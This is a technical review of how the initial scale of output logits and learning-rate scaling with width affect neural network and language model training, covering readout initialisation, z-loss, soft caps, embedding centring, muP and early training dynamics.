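Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe three open-weight language models with widths of 1024, 2048 and 3072 in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. They draw every weight from a normal distribution with $\sigma = 0.5/\sqrt m$, cut off at three standard deviations, and multiply the input embeddings by $\sqrt m$. An RMS norm precedes the readout, so $s$ is about 0.49 at all three widths. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the loss should start near 12.3.

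They note that DeepSeek-V3's scale of 0.006 fits the same rule at its width of 7168. Grok-1, Grok-2 and the first two generations of Gemma also multiply their embeddings by $\sqrt m$. All three Trinity models finished training without a loss spike, but the runs also used several other stabilising measures, so they cannot show how much this initialisation contributed.

Loopie, a pair of language models that apply each layer twice, has a slightly larger initial scale. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the variance of the embedding and readout weights to $1/m$, whether or not the two are shared, and multiply the input by $\sqrt m$. With an independent readout, this gives $s = 1$. The matrices inside the blocks have a smaller variance, $2/(5m)$, in line with the advice in *Spike No More*.

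*NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026), an encoder for text and images, saves parameters by sharing factored embeddings between its input and output. It looks up each token in a table $E$ with 256 columns, then uses a matrix $P$ to project the result to the model's width. The output layer reuses both matrices, so the logits are $EP^\top h$, where $h$ is the encoder's output. Lac and Wu initialise the entries of $E$ with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}$ to keep the logits at order one.

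For an independent $h$, PyTorch's default weights in $P$ give $s = \sqrt{m/768}$, which is 1.15 for the smaller model (1024 units wide) and 1.53 for the larger (1792 units). But $h$ is not independent at the start of training. Lac and Wu set the output projections of all residual branches to zero, so the untrained blocks pass the token vector through unchanged. NeoMME is trained to fill in masked tokens, and at every masked position that vector is the mask token's. If the mask token has an ordinary row in the table, its own logit in the smaller model starts near 37, compared with a few units for the others. The loss would then also start near 37, instead of near $\ln C = 11.8$, and stay high until training pushed that logit down.

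### Readouts that start at zero

A readout whose weights are all zero gives exactly uniform probabilities and a loss of exactly $\ln C$. It also blocks learning in the rest of the network for one step. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the hidden vector is

$$\nabla_h L = W^\top(p - q),$$

which is zero when $W = 0$, so every earlier layer receives a zero gradient. The readout's own gradient, $(p-q)h^\top$, is not zero, and the first step gives each class a different row.

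Suppose that first step is plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch of $N$ examples. The readout becomes

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,h_j^\top.$$

The gradient first reaches the hidden vectors on the second step. While the probabilities are still close to uniform, it pulls each $h_i$ towards the hidden vectors of its own class with weight $1 - 1/C$, and away from those of other classes with weight $1/C$. This gradient therefore tends to group examples by class, and its size is proportional to $\eta$.

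The Adam optimiser removes most of this dependence on size because it divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its magnitude. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a parameter whose gradient was zero on the first step moves by $\sqrt{1+\beta_2}/(1+\beta_1)$, or 73 per cent of the learning rate, on the second. A zero readout delays an Adam-trained network by about one step.

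A shared matrix cannot start at zero, because every token would then enter the network as the same zero vector. In a bias-free model $h$ would be zero too, so the readout would receive no gradient. Zeroing the output projections of residual branches, as in NeoMME, is a separate technique that makes the blocks start as identity maps. The readout is still random and the logits can be large, so experiments on this technique don't test a zero readout. A model that zeroes both the readout and these projections starts learning more slowly, because the readout changes on the first step, the projections on the second and the weights behind them on the third.

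### Experiments that change only the last layer

The largest reported effect of a near-zero last layer comes from robotics. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot arms to reach a state shown in a goal image. One encoder turns the robot's situation and action into a vector, another does the same for the goal, and their inner product is a single logit. A sigmoid turns it into the probability that the action leads to the goal.

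Cold initialisation draws the final weights of both encoders uniformly from between $-10^{-12}$ and $10^{-12}$. On a drawer task, the robot succeeded 82 per cent of the time with this range, against 33 per cent with $\pm10^{-4}$. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 71 per cent with $\pm10^{-16}$ and 83 per cent with $\pm10^{-12}$. Neither warming up the learning rate over 100,000 steps nor using a tenfold smaller learning rate for the last layers reproduced the gain from cold initialisation.

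The initial probabilities cannot explain this gain, because both networks start by giving every pair a probability of one half. With a range of $10^{-4}$, a last hidden layer of 1024 units with activations of order 1 and output vectors of 16 entries, the baseline's logits are already only around $10^{-5}$. The baseline's initial weights are also unusually small, since PyTorch's default range for a layer of that width is $\pm0.03$, about 300 times wider.

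Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to closer alignment between the vectors of matching pairs, which they measured by cosine similarity. But multiplying a weight matrix by a constant changes the length of its outputs and not their direction, so the range can affect the cosine only through something else, such as a bias term or a safeguard against division by zero. The gain is well documented on their tasks, but its cause is unresolved.

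In language models, the readout's initial scale has almost no effect on the best loss, at least over a moderate range. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) trained transformers under muP, a set of rules for how initial scales and learning rates change with width, and then switched only the readout to the standard initialisation. At each model's best learning rate, validation loss barely changed, going from 2.953 to 2.951 at width 512 and from 2.511 to 2.509 at width 2048. At width 512 the standard readout was worse at high learning rates, with a loss of 3.582 at the highest rate, compared with 3.506 for the muP readout. A larger initial readout may therefore narrow the range of usable learning rates without changing the best result.

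The evidence for an exactly zero readout in language models is weaker. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a finding from *Tensor Programs V* that hyperparameters tuned on a small model carry over better to a larger one when the readout starts at zero. This finding is about how reliable tuning is, and does not show that a zero readout trains a better model.

### Logits that grow during training

A sensible $\sigma$ does not keep the logits small for long, and large logits can destabilise training through rounding errors. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class should get a probability of 0.142. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256, so 128.5 becomes 128 and the probability falls to 0.091. Subtracting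 128 from every logit before rounding would have avoided the error without changing the exact probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The most widely used remedy is z-loss, a penalty added to the training loss:

$$L_z = \lambda\,(\ln Z)^2,\qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}.$$

In the example, $\ln Z$ is 130.5 and the penalty is 1.7 nats. At the start of training, when $\ln Z$ is near 11, the penalty is 0.012 nats. Its gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $2\lambda\,p_k\ln Z$, so it acts mainly on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It has almost no effect on a logit that drifts towards minus infinity, because that token's probability is almost zero. Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Chameleon among the models that use z-loss, and Trinity's training code also includes it.

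Gemma 2 instead passes each logit through a soft cap,

$$z \leftarrow c\,\tanh(z/c),\qquad c = 30.$$

A logit of 1 is almost unchanged, 30 becomes 22.8 and 60 becomes 28.9. Unlike z-loss, the cap is part of the model and still applies after training.

Output embedding centring subtracts the average of the readout's rows, $\mu$, from each row after every optimiser step. For a given $h$, this subtracts the average logit, $\mu\cdot h$, from every logit, so the probabilities, the loss and the logit standard deviation stay the same. A milder version adds the penalty $\lambda\|\mu\|^2$ to the loss.

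The average row $\mu$ moves only because of the optimiser. For one example, the gradient for row $k$ is $(p_k - q_k)h$, and $p_k - q_k$ sums to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes $\mu$. Adam rescales each entry by its own gradient history, which magnifies the small gradients of rare tokens, and the updates no longer cancel. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the common shift to this rescaling. In their own runs, $\mu$ also aligned with the hidden vectors in the setups prone to divergence, so the shift in the weights produced a large offset in the logits.

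They compared the methods on transformers of 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The readouts started at $\sigma = 1/\sqrt m$. For each method they averaged, over the learning rates, how far the loss lay above its best value, capping failed runs at the initial loss. A lower number means that training tolerates a wider range of learning rates. These are the results for models with a separate readout:

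| Method | 16M | 29M | 57M | 109M | 221M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.508 | 0.344 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.381 | 0.102 | 0.231 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| Soft cap | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Penalty on $\mu$ | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Centring | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.061 |

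Stollenwerk and colleagues rank the last three methods as equal, ahead of z-loss, with weight decay further behind. Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, and at 57 million parameters weight decay beat z-loss, so small differences mean little. The results with shared embeddings were similar. The experiments used small models and were run by the inventors of centring, who did not test whether the ranking holds for models a thousand times larger.

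They describe z-loss and soft caps as treatments of a symptom and the shifted embeddings as the cause. Their experiment supports this for logits made large by an offset common to all of them. With a separate readout, centring doesn't change the output probabilities in exact arithmetic, so its benefit must come from smaller rounding errors, and the offset must have been a main source of the instability. The argument is weaker when the input and output embeddings share a matrix, because subtracting $\mu$ from it would also shift every input embedding.

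Centring the logits doesn't change their spread, which cross-entropy training increases, including on examples the model already gets right. Z-loss doesn't limit the spread either, because a model can keep $\ln Z$ at zero with its top logit at 0 and all the others at $-100$. Weight decay on the readout weakly opposes the growth. A soft cap at 30 limits the gap between any two logits to 60, which still allows a probability indistinguishable from 1.

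If the logits are too large at the first step, the cause is $\sigma$, and reducing it is better than adding a cap. With the shared readout at $s = 27.7$, the largest logit is about 117. The cap would bring that logit down to 30, but the slope of the tanh there is only 0.0016. The gradient that should lower the wrong token's score would be multiplied by that slope before reaching the weights, making it about 600 times smaller.

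## How width changes the logits, at the start and after the first updates

The logits of an untrained network grow with the width $m$ only if the readout's initial scale $\sigma$ stays the same as $m$ increases. Most initialisation schemes shrink $\sigma$ as the layers widen, which keeps the logits at the same size or makes them smaller. A single training step can then change their size greatly, because it moves the logits by an amount proportional to the width times the learning rate.

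### The starting size at three widths

With a normalisation layer before the readout, the hidden vector has length $\sqrt m$ and the logits start at a scale of $s = \sigma\sqrt m$. Whether this scale grows with width depends on how $\sigma$ is set as a function of $m$.

At initialisation, if the output weights have a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the logit scale $s$ grows with the width $m$ as $\sqrt m$. If the weights have variance $1/m$, then $\sigma = 1/\sqrt m$ and $s$ is 1 at every width. He's scheme and PyTorch's default differ from this only by constant factors. The maximal update parameterisation (muP) makes $\sigma$ proportional to $1/m$, so the logits shrink as $1/\sqrt m$. The version in *Tensor Programs V* gets the same result from a fixed $\sigma$ and a logit multiplier that falls as $1/m$.

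Under Glorot's rule, the effect of width depends on the number of classes $C$, because the readout variance is $2/(m+C)$. With ten classes this is almost $2/m$, so the logits barely change with width. With a vocabulary much larger than $m$ it is almost $2/C$, so the logits grow with width as they do under a fixed $\sigma$.

| Readout | $s$ at $m=256$ | $m=1024$ | $m=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma = 0.02$ | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
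| Glorot, 50,257 tokens | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Variance $1/m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| muP, $\sigma = 1/m$ | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| muP, matched to variance $1/m$ at width 256 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without normalisation layers, a fixed $\sigma$ has a much larger effect because the effect compounds across layers. The eight-hidden-layer classifier has eight weight matrices with $m$ inputs, and each multiplies the typical signal by a factor proportional to $\sqrt m$. The logits therefore grow as $m^4$. Going from 256 to 4096 units makes them 65,536 times larger, compared with 4 times when a normalisation layer precedes the readout.

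Wider layers produce longer hidden vectors, and Masarczyk and colleagues argue that this is why width raises the logit norm. But for a random readout, the Frobenius bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt m$. With variance $1/m$, the bound gives an $s$ of 16, 32 and 64 at the three widths, while the actual value stays at 1.

Their other argument comes from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. SimCLR, one such method for images, puts a small network called a projection head between the main network and the loss. Masarczyk and colleagues note that such heads are typically much wider than the network below them, and cite work in which removing the head collapsed the spectrum of the representations and hurt performance on later tasks. This is weak evidence about width, because removing a head takes out whole layers and changes which representation the loss acts on.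 SimCLR's loss also compares output vectors by their cosine, so their length does not affect the softmax.

Their controlled experiments on a fully connected network varied initialisation, temperature and normalisation, but kept every hidden layer at 2048 units. A direct test would vary the width at fixed $\sigma\sqrt m$, then vary $\sigma\sqrt m$ at a single width.

### The first step moves the logits by $m$ times the learning rate

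For one example, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the readout by $-\eta(p-q)h^\top$. Applying this change to the same hidden vector gives

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,(p-q)\,h^\top h = -\eta\,m\,(p-q).$$

The $m$ terms in each initial logit have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt m$. In the update, the terms are the squares $h_j^2$, which don't cancel, so their sum grows as $m$.

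In an untrained network with ten classes and nearly uniform probabilities, the step raises the correct logit by $0.9\,\eta m$ and lowers each of the others by $0.1\,\eta m$, so the correct class gains a lead of $\eta m$. The table shows this lead for three ways of setting the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Lead at $m=256$ | $m=1024$ | $m=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every width | 2.6 | 10.2 | 41.0 |
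| 0.01 at width 256, then falling as $1/\sqrt m$ | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 at width 256, then falling as $1/m$ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A lead of 2.6 gives the correct class a probability of 59 per cent, a lead of 10.2 gives it 99.97 per cent, and a lead of 41 leaves a total of only about $10^{-17}$ for the other classes. With a fixed learning rate, the widest network memorises the example in one step.

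The step also moves the logits of other examples, by an amount proportional to the inner product of their hidden vectors with the training example's. In the eight-layer ReLU network with He weights, the hidden vectors of two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.83. A step on a picture of a cat therefore moves the logits for an unrelated picture of a truck towards "cat", 83 per cent as far as it moves the cat picture's own logits.

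The initial logit norm therefore cannot determine the norm during training. At width 4096, a muP readout with $\sigma = 1/m$ starts with logits of size $s = 0.016$. If its learning rate gives the correct class a lead of 2.6 on the first step, that lead is over 160 times $s$.

### Three parameterisations

Updates to the hidden layers also change the logits, which is why muP uses a small readout. The gradient that reaches the last hidden vector $h$ is $W^\top(p-q)$, so training moves $h$ along the rows of the readout $W$. The resulting logit change, $W\Delta h$, therefore involves $WW^\top$. When there are far fewer classes than hidden units, $WW^\top$ is close to $m\sigma^2$ times the identity, so if the entries of $h$ change by order one, the logits change by about $m\sigma$. This is $\sqrt m$ when $\sigma = 1/\sqrt m$, or 64 at width 4096, but 1 at every width when $\sigma = 1/m$.

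Three parameterisations are common in theory and practice. The standard parameterisation draws weights with variance proportional to 1/fan-in and uses one learning rate for every layer. The neural-tangent parameterisation draws all weights with standard deviation 1 and multiplies each layer's output by $1/\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$. This gives the same initial network as the standard parameterisation, but the effect of each update is $m$ times smaller because the multiplier appears once in the gradient and again when the updated weights act on the activations. For plain gradient descent, muP uses the small readout with learning rates of $\eta m$ for the first layer, $\eta$ for the hidden layers and $\eta/m$ for the readout.

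| Plain gradient descent | Standard | Neural-tangent | muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start | 1 | 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Logit change in the first step | $\eta m$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Change in the first hidden layer | $\eta/\sqrt m$ | $\eta/\sqrt m$ | $\eta$ |
| Change in later hidden layers | $\eta\sqrt m$ | $\eta/\sqrt m$ | $\eta$ |

The entries show how each quantity depends on width, leaving out constants. The standard and neural-tangent networks are identical before training, but they respond to the same learning rate in opposite ways as they widen. In a wide neural-tangent network, training changes the logits but hardly changes the hidden features. In muP, every layer changes by an amount that doesn't depend on width.

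The table also shows that, in the standard parameterisation, no scaling of $\eta$ with width both keeps the logit change bounded and keeps the hidden layers learning. To keep the logit change bounded, $\eta$ must fall as $1/m$, but the hidden layers then change by only $1/\sqrt m$. To keep the hidden layers learning at large width, $\eta$ must fall no faster than $1/\sqrt m$, and the logits then grow as $\sqrt m$.

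### Why cross-entropy tolerates diverging logits

Practitioners successfully train networks in the standard parameterisation with learning rates well above the $1/m$ limit. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. They set the learning rate to $\eta_0\,m^{-a}$ in a network with at least two hidden layers and analysed training over a fixed number of gradient steps as the width goes to infinity.

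| Exponent $a$ | Logits | Hidden layers after the first | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \ge 1$ | bounded | change vanishes | stable | stable |
| $\tfrac12 \le a < 1$ | grow as $m^{1-a}$ | change by $m^{1/2-a}$ | stable | diverges |
| $a < \tfrac12$ | diverge | diverge | diverges | diverges |

They call the middle row controlled divergence. At its edge, $a = \tfrac12$, the logits grow as $\sqrt m$ while the later hidden layers change by the same amount at every width. The first layer still stops learning, because its input has a fixed number of entries, so no sum over $m$ terms offsets the small gradient.

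The gradient with respect to the logits explains this. Under cross-entropy it is $p-q$, whose norm never exceeds $\sqrt2$, so the next step stays bounded however large the logits are. Under squared error it is $z-q$, which grows with the logits. If only the readout is trained, repeatedly on the same example, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta m$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/m$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is $-1.56$ at width $m=256$, and the error is 85 times larger after ten steps. At width 4096 the factor is about $-40$, and the error is $10^{16}$ times larger after ten steps.

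The limit at $a = \tfrac12$ comes from the weight matrices between hidden layers, and it also applies under cross-entropy. The gradient reaching a hidden layer has entries of size about $1/\sqrt m$. The weight update is aligned with the incoming activations, which multiplies its effect by $m$, so the layer's weighted sums change by about $\eta\sqrt m$. If $\eta$ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$, this change grows with width. Each later layer amplifies it, and the larger weights produce larger gradients on the next step. A network with one hidden layer has no such matrix, so its learning rate can stay constant as width grows.

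The proofs cover a smooth approximation to ReLU and training on one example at a time. For $a < \tfrac12$ under cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues give a scaling argument instead of a full proof. Their claim that the training loss stays bounded under controlled divergence is too strong, because cross-entropy on a confidently wrong prediction is about as large as the gap between the logits. After a network has just fitted one example, its loss on the next can therefore grow with width if the two belong to different classes. The gradient still stays bounded, which keeps training stable.

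Putting a softmax inside the squared error bounds the output but does not make large learning rates usable. The gradient then includes the softmax's derivative, which is close to zero when the logits are large, so the gradient can vanish. Haas and colleagues found that adding the softmax did not make the best learning rate fall more slowly with width.

Adam changes the exponents because it moves every weight by roughly $\eta$, which has an effect of about $\eta m$ on a layer with $m$ inputs. A learning rate proportional to $1/m$ keeps all the later hidden layers learning, but the logits still grow as $\sqrt m$ because the changed features pass through the initial readout. Preventing this growth would require a rate proportional to $m^{-3/2}$. For Adam with a rate proportional to $m^{-a}$, the range of controlled divergence is therefore $1 \le a < \tfrac32$.

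### What the experiments found

In the most direct test of the update laws, Haas and colleagues trained small ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They used plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate that fell as $1/\sqrt m$, and averaged over four random seeds. They multiplied each layer's accumulated weight change by its incoming activations to separate that layer's own contribution from the effect of changes in its input. The first layer's contribution fell as $1/m$, the second hidden layer's stayed constant and the readout's grew as $\sqrt m$. These trends were clear even at widths of 512 and below. The total change in activations gave the right exponents for the later layers only from a width of about 4000, because learning in the first layer obscured them at smaller widths.

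A second test shows that the initial readout keeps influencing training. With a learning rate that did not fall with width, the contributions of the hidden layers grew more slowly than the theory predicts, by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Starting the readout at zero restored the predicted exponents. Gradients reach the hidden layers through the readout, whose initial weights were still much larger than its accumulated updates at widths up to 16,384. Extrapolating the two trends, Haas and colleagues estimate that the updates would become larger than the initial weights at a width of around 40 million. In networks of ordinary size, the initial scale of the readout can therefore still set the size of the hidden-layer gradients after the logits have moved far from their initial values.

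They then measured the largest learning rate at which training still succeeded. For eight-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this limit fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$ under cross-entropy and $1/m$ under squared error, as predicted. The best learning rate was usually close to the limit. Each run was a single pass through the data, so the results apply to early training.

The language-model experiments used six-block GPTs with widths of 256, 1024 and 4096 and 30 million, 167 million and 1.4 billion parameters respectively. With plain gradient descent, both the largest stable learning rate and the best one again fell as about $1/\sqrt m$. With Adam, the best learning rate fell as roughly $1/\sqrt m$ when the normalisation layers had trainable gains, and closer to $1/m$ when they did not. Haas and colleagues explain that a gain acts like a weight with a single input, so at large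 width it needs a larger learning rate than a wide matrix to have any effect. The Adam results come from one seed and three widths, so the fitted exponents are rough.

They also tested two other explanations for the large learning rates. The first was that wide networks lose alignment, but their alignment ratios barely changed with width, which rules this out. The second was the catapult effect, in which the loss rises at first and training then settles in a flatter region. This effect could not account for the gap, because the largest stable rate still fell as $1/m$ in a two-layer linear model with squared error and the standard parameterisation.

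In eight-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the best learning rate for each width, cross-entropy's accuracy advantage over squared error was larger under the standard parameterisation than under muP. This fits the theory, because squared error limits the standard network to learning rates at which its hidden features barely change. Haas and colleagues suggest that growing logits may explain some of the overconfidence of wide networks, and that wide muP networks may be better calibrated, but they did not test either idea.

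### Where the growth still causes trouble

Learning-rate transfer means that the best learning rate for a small model is also the best for a larger one, which stable training does not guarantee. Transfer matters because searching over learning rates takes little compute on a small model but often too much on the final one.

The clearest failure involves a hybrid that keeps the standard initialisation but takes its learning rates from muP. As Haas and colleagues recount, Everett and colleagues (2024) had recommended this combination for transformers trained with Adam, for its validation loss as well as its learning-rate transfer. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic classification task, with both plain gradient descent and Adam, the largest stable learning rate stayed constant as width increased, but the best rate fell. A rate tuned on the small network would therefore have been too high for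 the large one. Haas and colleagues point to the growing logits, which make training depend on width, but leave the exact mechanism open.

The difference between images and text probably comes from the number of classes. A ten-class readout responds to only a few directions, and hidden features can align with them. A large-vocabulary readout stretches every direction almost equally, so aligning with particular directions barely increases the overall logit norm until the width becomes comparable to the vocabulary size.

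Haas and colleagues suggest a readout scale that covers both cases:

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{m}{\sqrt C} + \sqrt m\right)^{-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{m/C}}.$$

The denominator of $s$ is the factor by which the spectral bound exceeds the typical logit norm for a random readout. The rule therefore fixes the size of the largest possible logits, and the initial logits are smaller.

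| Classes | $s$ at $m=256$ | $m=1024$ | $m=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.090 | 0.047 |
| 50,257 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The rule is close to muP for ten classes, where $s$ nearly halves each time the width quadruples, and close to the standard initialisation for a large vocabulary.

### Normalised transformers

The output layer of nGPT, a normalised transformer, is a cosine classifier with a learned scale for each token. With that scale set to 1, its initial logits therefore shrink with width $m$ as $1/\sqrt m$.

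*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* compares two ways of setting the initial logit scale. The muP-style option leaves the scale at 1, so the logits start at $1/\sqrt m$, and sets the readout's learning rate so that they change by order one in the first steps. The other, used in the new νGPT parameterisation, starts the scale in proportion to $\sqrt m$ and lowers the learning rate to match, so the logits have the same order of magnitude at the start and during training. The two performed essentially the same in a comparison that changed only the initial scale and the readout's learning rate.

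That result is limited evidence about logit size, because both methods start with tiny logits. The νGPT scale equals 1 at a base width of 1020, so its logits start with a standard deviation of about 0.031 at every width. The muP-style logits start at 0.035 at width 816 and at 0.016 at width 4080. All of these give almost uniform probabilities over the vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. The comparison shows that shrinking tiny logits further with width hardly matters, but it does not test logits with a standard deviation near 1.

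The two analyses appear to disagree about whether changes in the hidden features stay aligned with the initial readout as the width grows. Haas and colleagues found that they do, which is the case muP guards against. The analysis of normalised transformers measures how the root-mean-square logit change scales with width, where an exponent of 1 means full alignment and $\tfrac12$ means none. The exponent was $\tfrac12$, and the analysis concludes that muP's assumption about the readout is too cautious.

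A large vocabulary would produce both results with or without alignment. The measured nGPT model was 1224 units wide. A random readout with 100,352 rows stretches every vector of that dimension by the same factor to within about 11 per cent, so the exponent must fall between about 0.48 and 0.52 however the features change. Haas and colleagues divided the size of the logit change by the largest stretch the readout allows. For their language models, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, this ratio cannot fall below about 0.56 even at width 4096.

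An average over the vocabulary can also hide a large change in the logit that matters most. If the correct token's logit changed by 64 at width 4096 while all the others changed by about 1, the root-mean-square change would be only 1.02, even though the loss depends heavily on the correct token's logit. Settling the question would require measuring that logit, or using a network with far fewer classes than hidden units.

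The exponent is more informative for the weight updates, because an update is not a random matrix. In the same nGPT run, the updates' exponent was briefly high at the start and then settled between 0.5 and 0.6. Its average, weighted by how much the loss fell at each moment, was near $\tfrac34$. νGPT therefore scales the learning rates of the hidden layers and the readout as $m^{-3/4}$, between the $1/m$ that full alignment requires and the $1/\sqrt m$ that would suffice with no alignment.

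*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* tested the rule on 12-layer models from 816 to 4080 units wide, with 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, each trained on about 21 billion tokens. The best learning rate for the original nGPT changed with width. With muP-style corrections it drifted slightly upwards, and with νGPT it stayed essentially the same, without raising the loss. Performance was quite sensitive to the size of the readout's updates, and halving the readout's learning rate improved the results, but the starting scale of the logits made almost no difference in these models.

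## The first phase of training: how small and large initial logits change the dynamics

The comparison of normalised transformers varied the starting size of the logits, but they were tiny in every run. Over a wider range, the starting size changes the first steps of training. Large random logits make a network confidently wrong, so training first shrinks them. Small logits give near-uniform predictions and have to grow. How long this shrinking or growth takes also depends on the learning rates and on any multiplier between the readout and the softmax, so two networks with identical initial probabilities can train very differently.

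### Undoing confident wrong guesses

Take one example and two classes, train only the readout, and let the steps be small enough to treat as continuous. Let $u$ be the lead of the correct logit over the wrong one. The wrong class has probability $1/(1+e^u)$, and each step raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong one by $\eta\|h\|^2$ times that probability. So

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2\eta\|h\|^2}{1+e^u}, \qquad\text{which integrates to}\qquad u + e^u = 2\eta\|h\|^2\,t + \text{constant}.$$

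In units of $1/(2\eta\|h\|^2)$ steps, this gives the following times:

| Change in the correct class's lead | Time |
|---|---|
| $-10$ to 0 | 11 |
| $-3$ to 0 | 4 |
| 0 to 5 | 152 |
| 0 to 10 | 22,035 |

While the network is confidently wrong, the lead rises at a constant speed, because cross-entropy's gradient does not grow with the size of the error. Once the network is right, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the lead grows, so the lead grows only as the logarithm of time. A network that starts 10 behind has an initial loss of 10 nats, against 0.69 for one that starts level, but it takes only 7 per cent longer to reach a lead of 5 (163 units of time against 152).

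Agarwala and colleagues derived a similar rule for whole networks. The time before the logits change appreciably is proportional to their initial norm, apart from a factor that varies little. In their experiments, accuracy rose sooner when the initial logits were small, but the accuracy curves looked alike late in training. When they divided time by the predicted timescale, the early parts of the curves coincided.

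They also trained wide residual networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using an initialisation that let them set the temperature and the initial logit norm independently. Test accuracy depended strongly on the temperature and only weakly on the initial norm, except that very large norms gave poor accuracy. They describe norms much greater than 1 as harmful, but this threshold does not carry over directly to a dataset of another size, because they define the norm over the whole training set, while softmax saturation depends on the size of individual logits.

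Very large initial logits can do lasting damage when the hidden features barely change during training. In that case, training adds a correction to the network's initial random function. The correction cancels the random logits on the training images, but on a new image it cancels only the part that can be predicted from the training images. The remainder is proportional to the initial logits and adds noise to the test predictions. Agarwala and colleagues also point out that the early dynamics are poorly conditioned when the logits are large. For instance, a training example that the network happens to get confidently right contributes almost no gradient.

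Large initial logits can slow part of learning even when the network already classifies every example correctly. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which every example has its own freely trainable hidden vector, with starting weights chosen so that only the singular values of the logits matrix change during training. With four classes, three singular values matter, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output. If two of them start at 20 and the third is close to zero, the correct class leads by 10 on every example. Their equations imply that the third singular value then grows about 5,500 times more slowly, relative to its size, than it would if all the logits were small.

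The errors that drive its growth have almost disappeared, so the logits keep a rank of about 2 for a very long time. Training in this model always ends with equal singular values, but a bad initialisation can delay this indefinitely. Garrod and colleagues show that starting from ordinary random weights close to zero steers training away from these slow regions.

Language models with conventional initial scales start close enough to uniform predictions that the deviation adds little to their loss. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, trained five models with 0.7 to 1.3 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.82 nats. Their initial losses were between about 10.9 and 11.7, at most 0.9 nats above uniform guessing. After 10,000 steps their validation losses were between 4.2 and 4.6, a fall of more than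 six nats.

### Growing out of near-uniform predictions

When the logits are close to zero, every example has nearly the same loss, about $\ln C$. Masarczyk and colleagues describe this as a symmetry of the loss landscape and suggest that it might hinder learning by making the gradients less diverse. But the gradients with respect to the logits, $p-q$, are still large and point in a different direction for each class. With ten classes and uniform probabilities, their length is 0.95, about two-thirds of the maximum.

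The gradient that reaches the hidden vector is $W^\top(p-q)$, so a readout a hundred times smaller gives the hidden layers a gradient a hundred times smaller. This gradient grows with the readout, and larger hidden vectors make the readout grow faster in turn. In the model of Garrod and colleagues, each small singular value of the logits grows at a rate proportional to its size, so starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 adds only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units to the time it needs to reach order one.

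Deep networks with small weights in every layer can take much longer to leave the first phase. In a chain of $L$ single linear units with equal weights $w$, the gradient for each weight contains the product of the other $L-1$, so $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^{L-1}$. For $L > 2$, the time to escape from a small start is proportional to $w^{-(L-2)}$. With nine weights, halving all of them makes the initial output 512 times smaller and the escape 128 times longer. If instead only the last weight were 512 times smaller, its gradient would be almost undiminished from the first step, and the delay would be short. So the initial logit norm alone does not determine how long the first phase lasts.

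A high temperature also means that the logits must eventually grow larger. With ten classes, the correct class reaches a probability of 99 per cent when its logit exceeds nine equal others by 6.8 at $T=1$, or by 680 at $T=100$. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) describes how training translation models at a temperature above 1 similarly produces larger logits, which counteract the smoothing. When the temperature is removed for decoding, the predictions are sharper than those of a model trained normally.

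### Measured growth and alignment

Masarczyk and colleagues tracked the norm of the logits matrix for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and found that it grew faster at high temperature than at the baseline of $T = 1$. Under their bound on $\|WA\|_F$, this growth can come from larger singular values, closer alignment of the singular vectors, or both.

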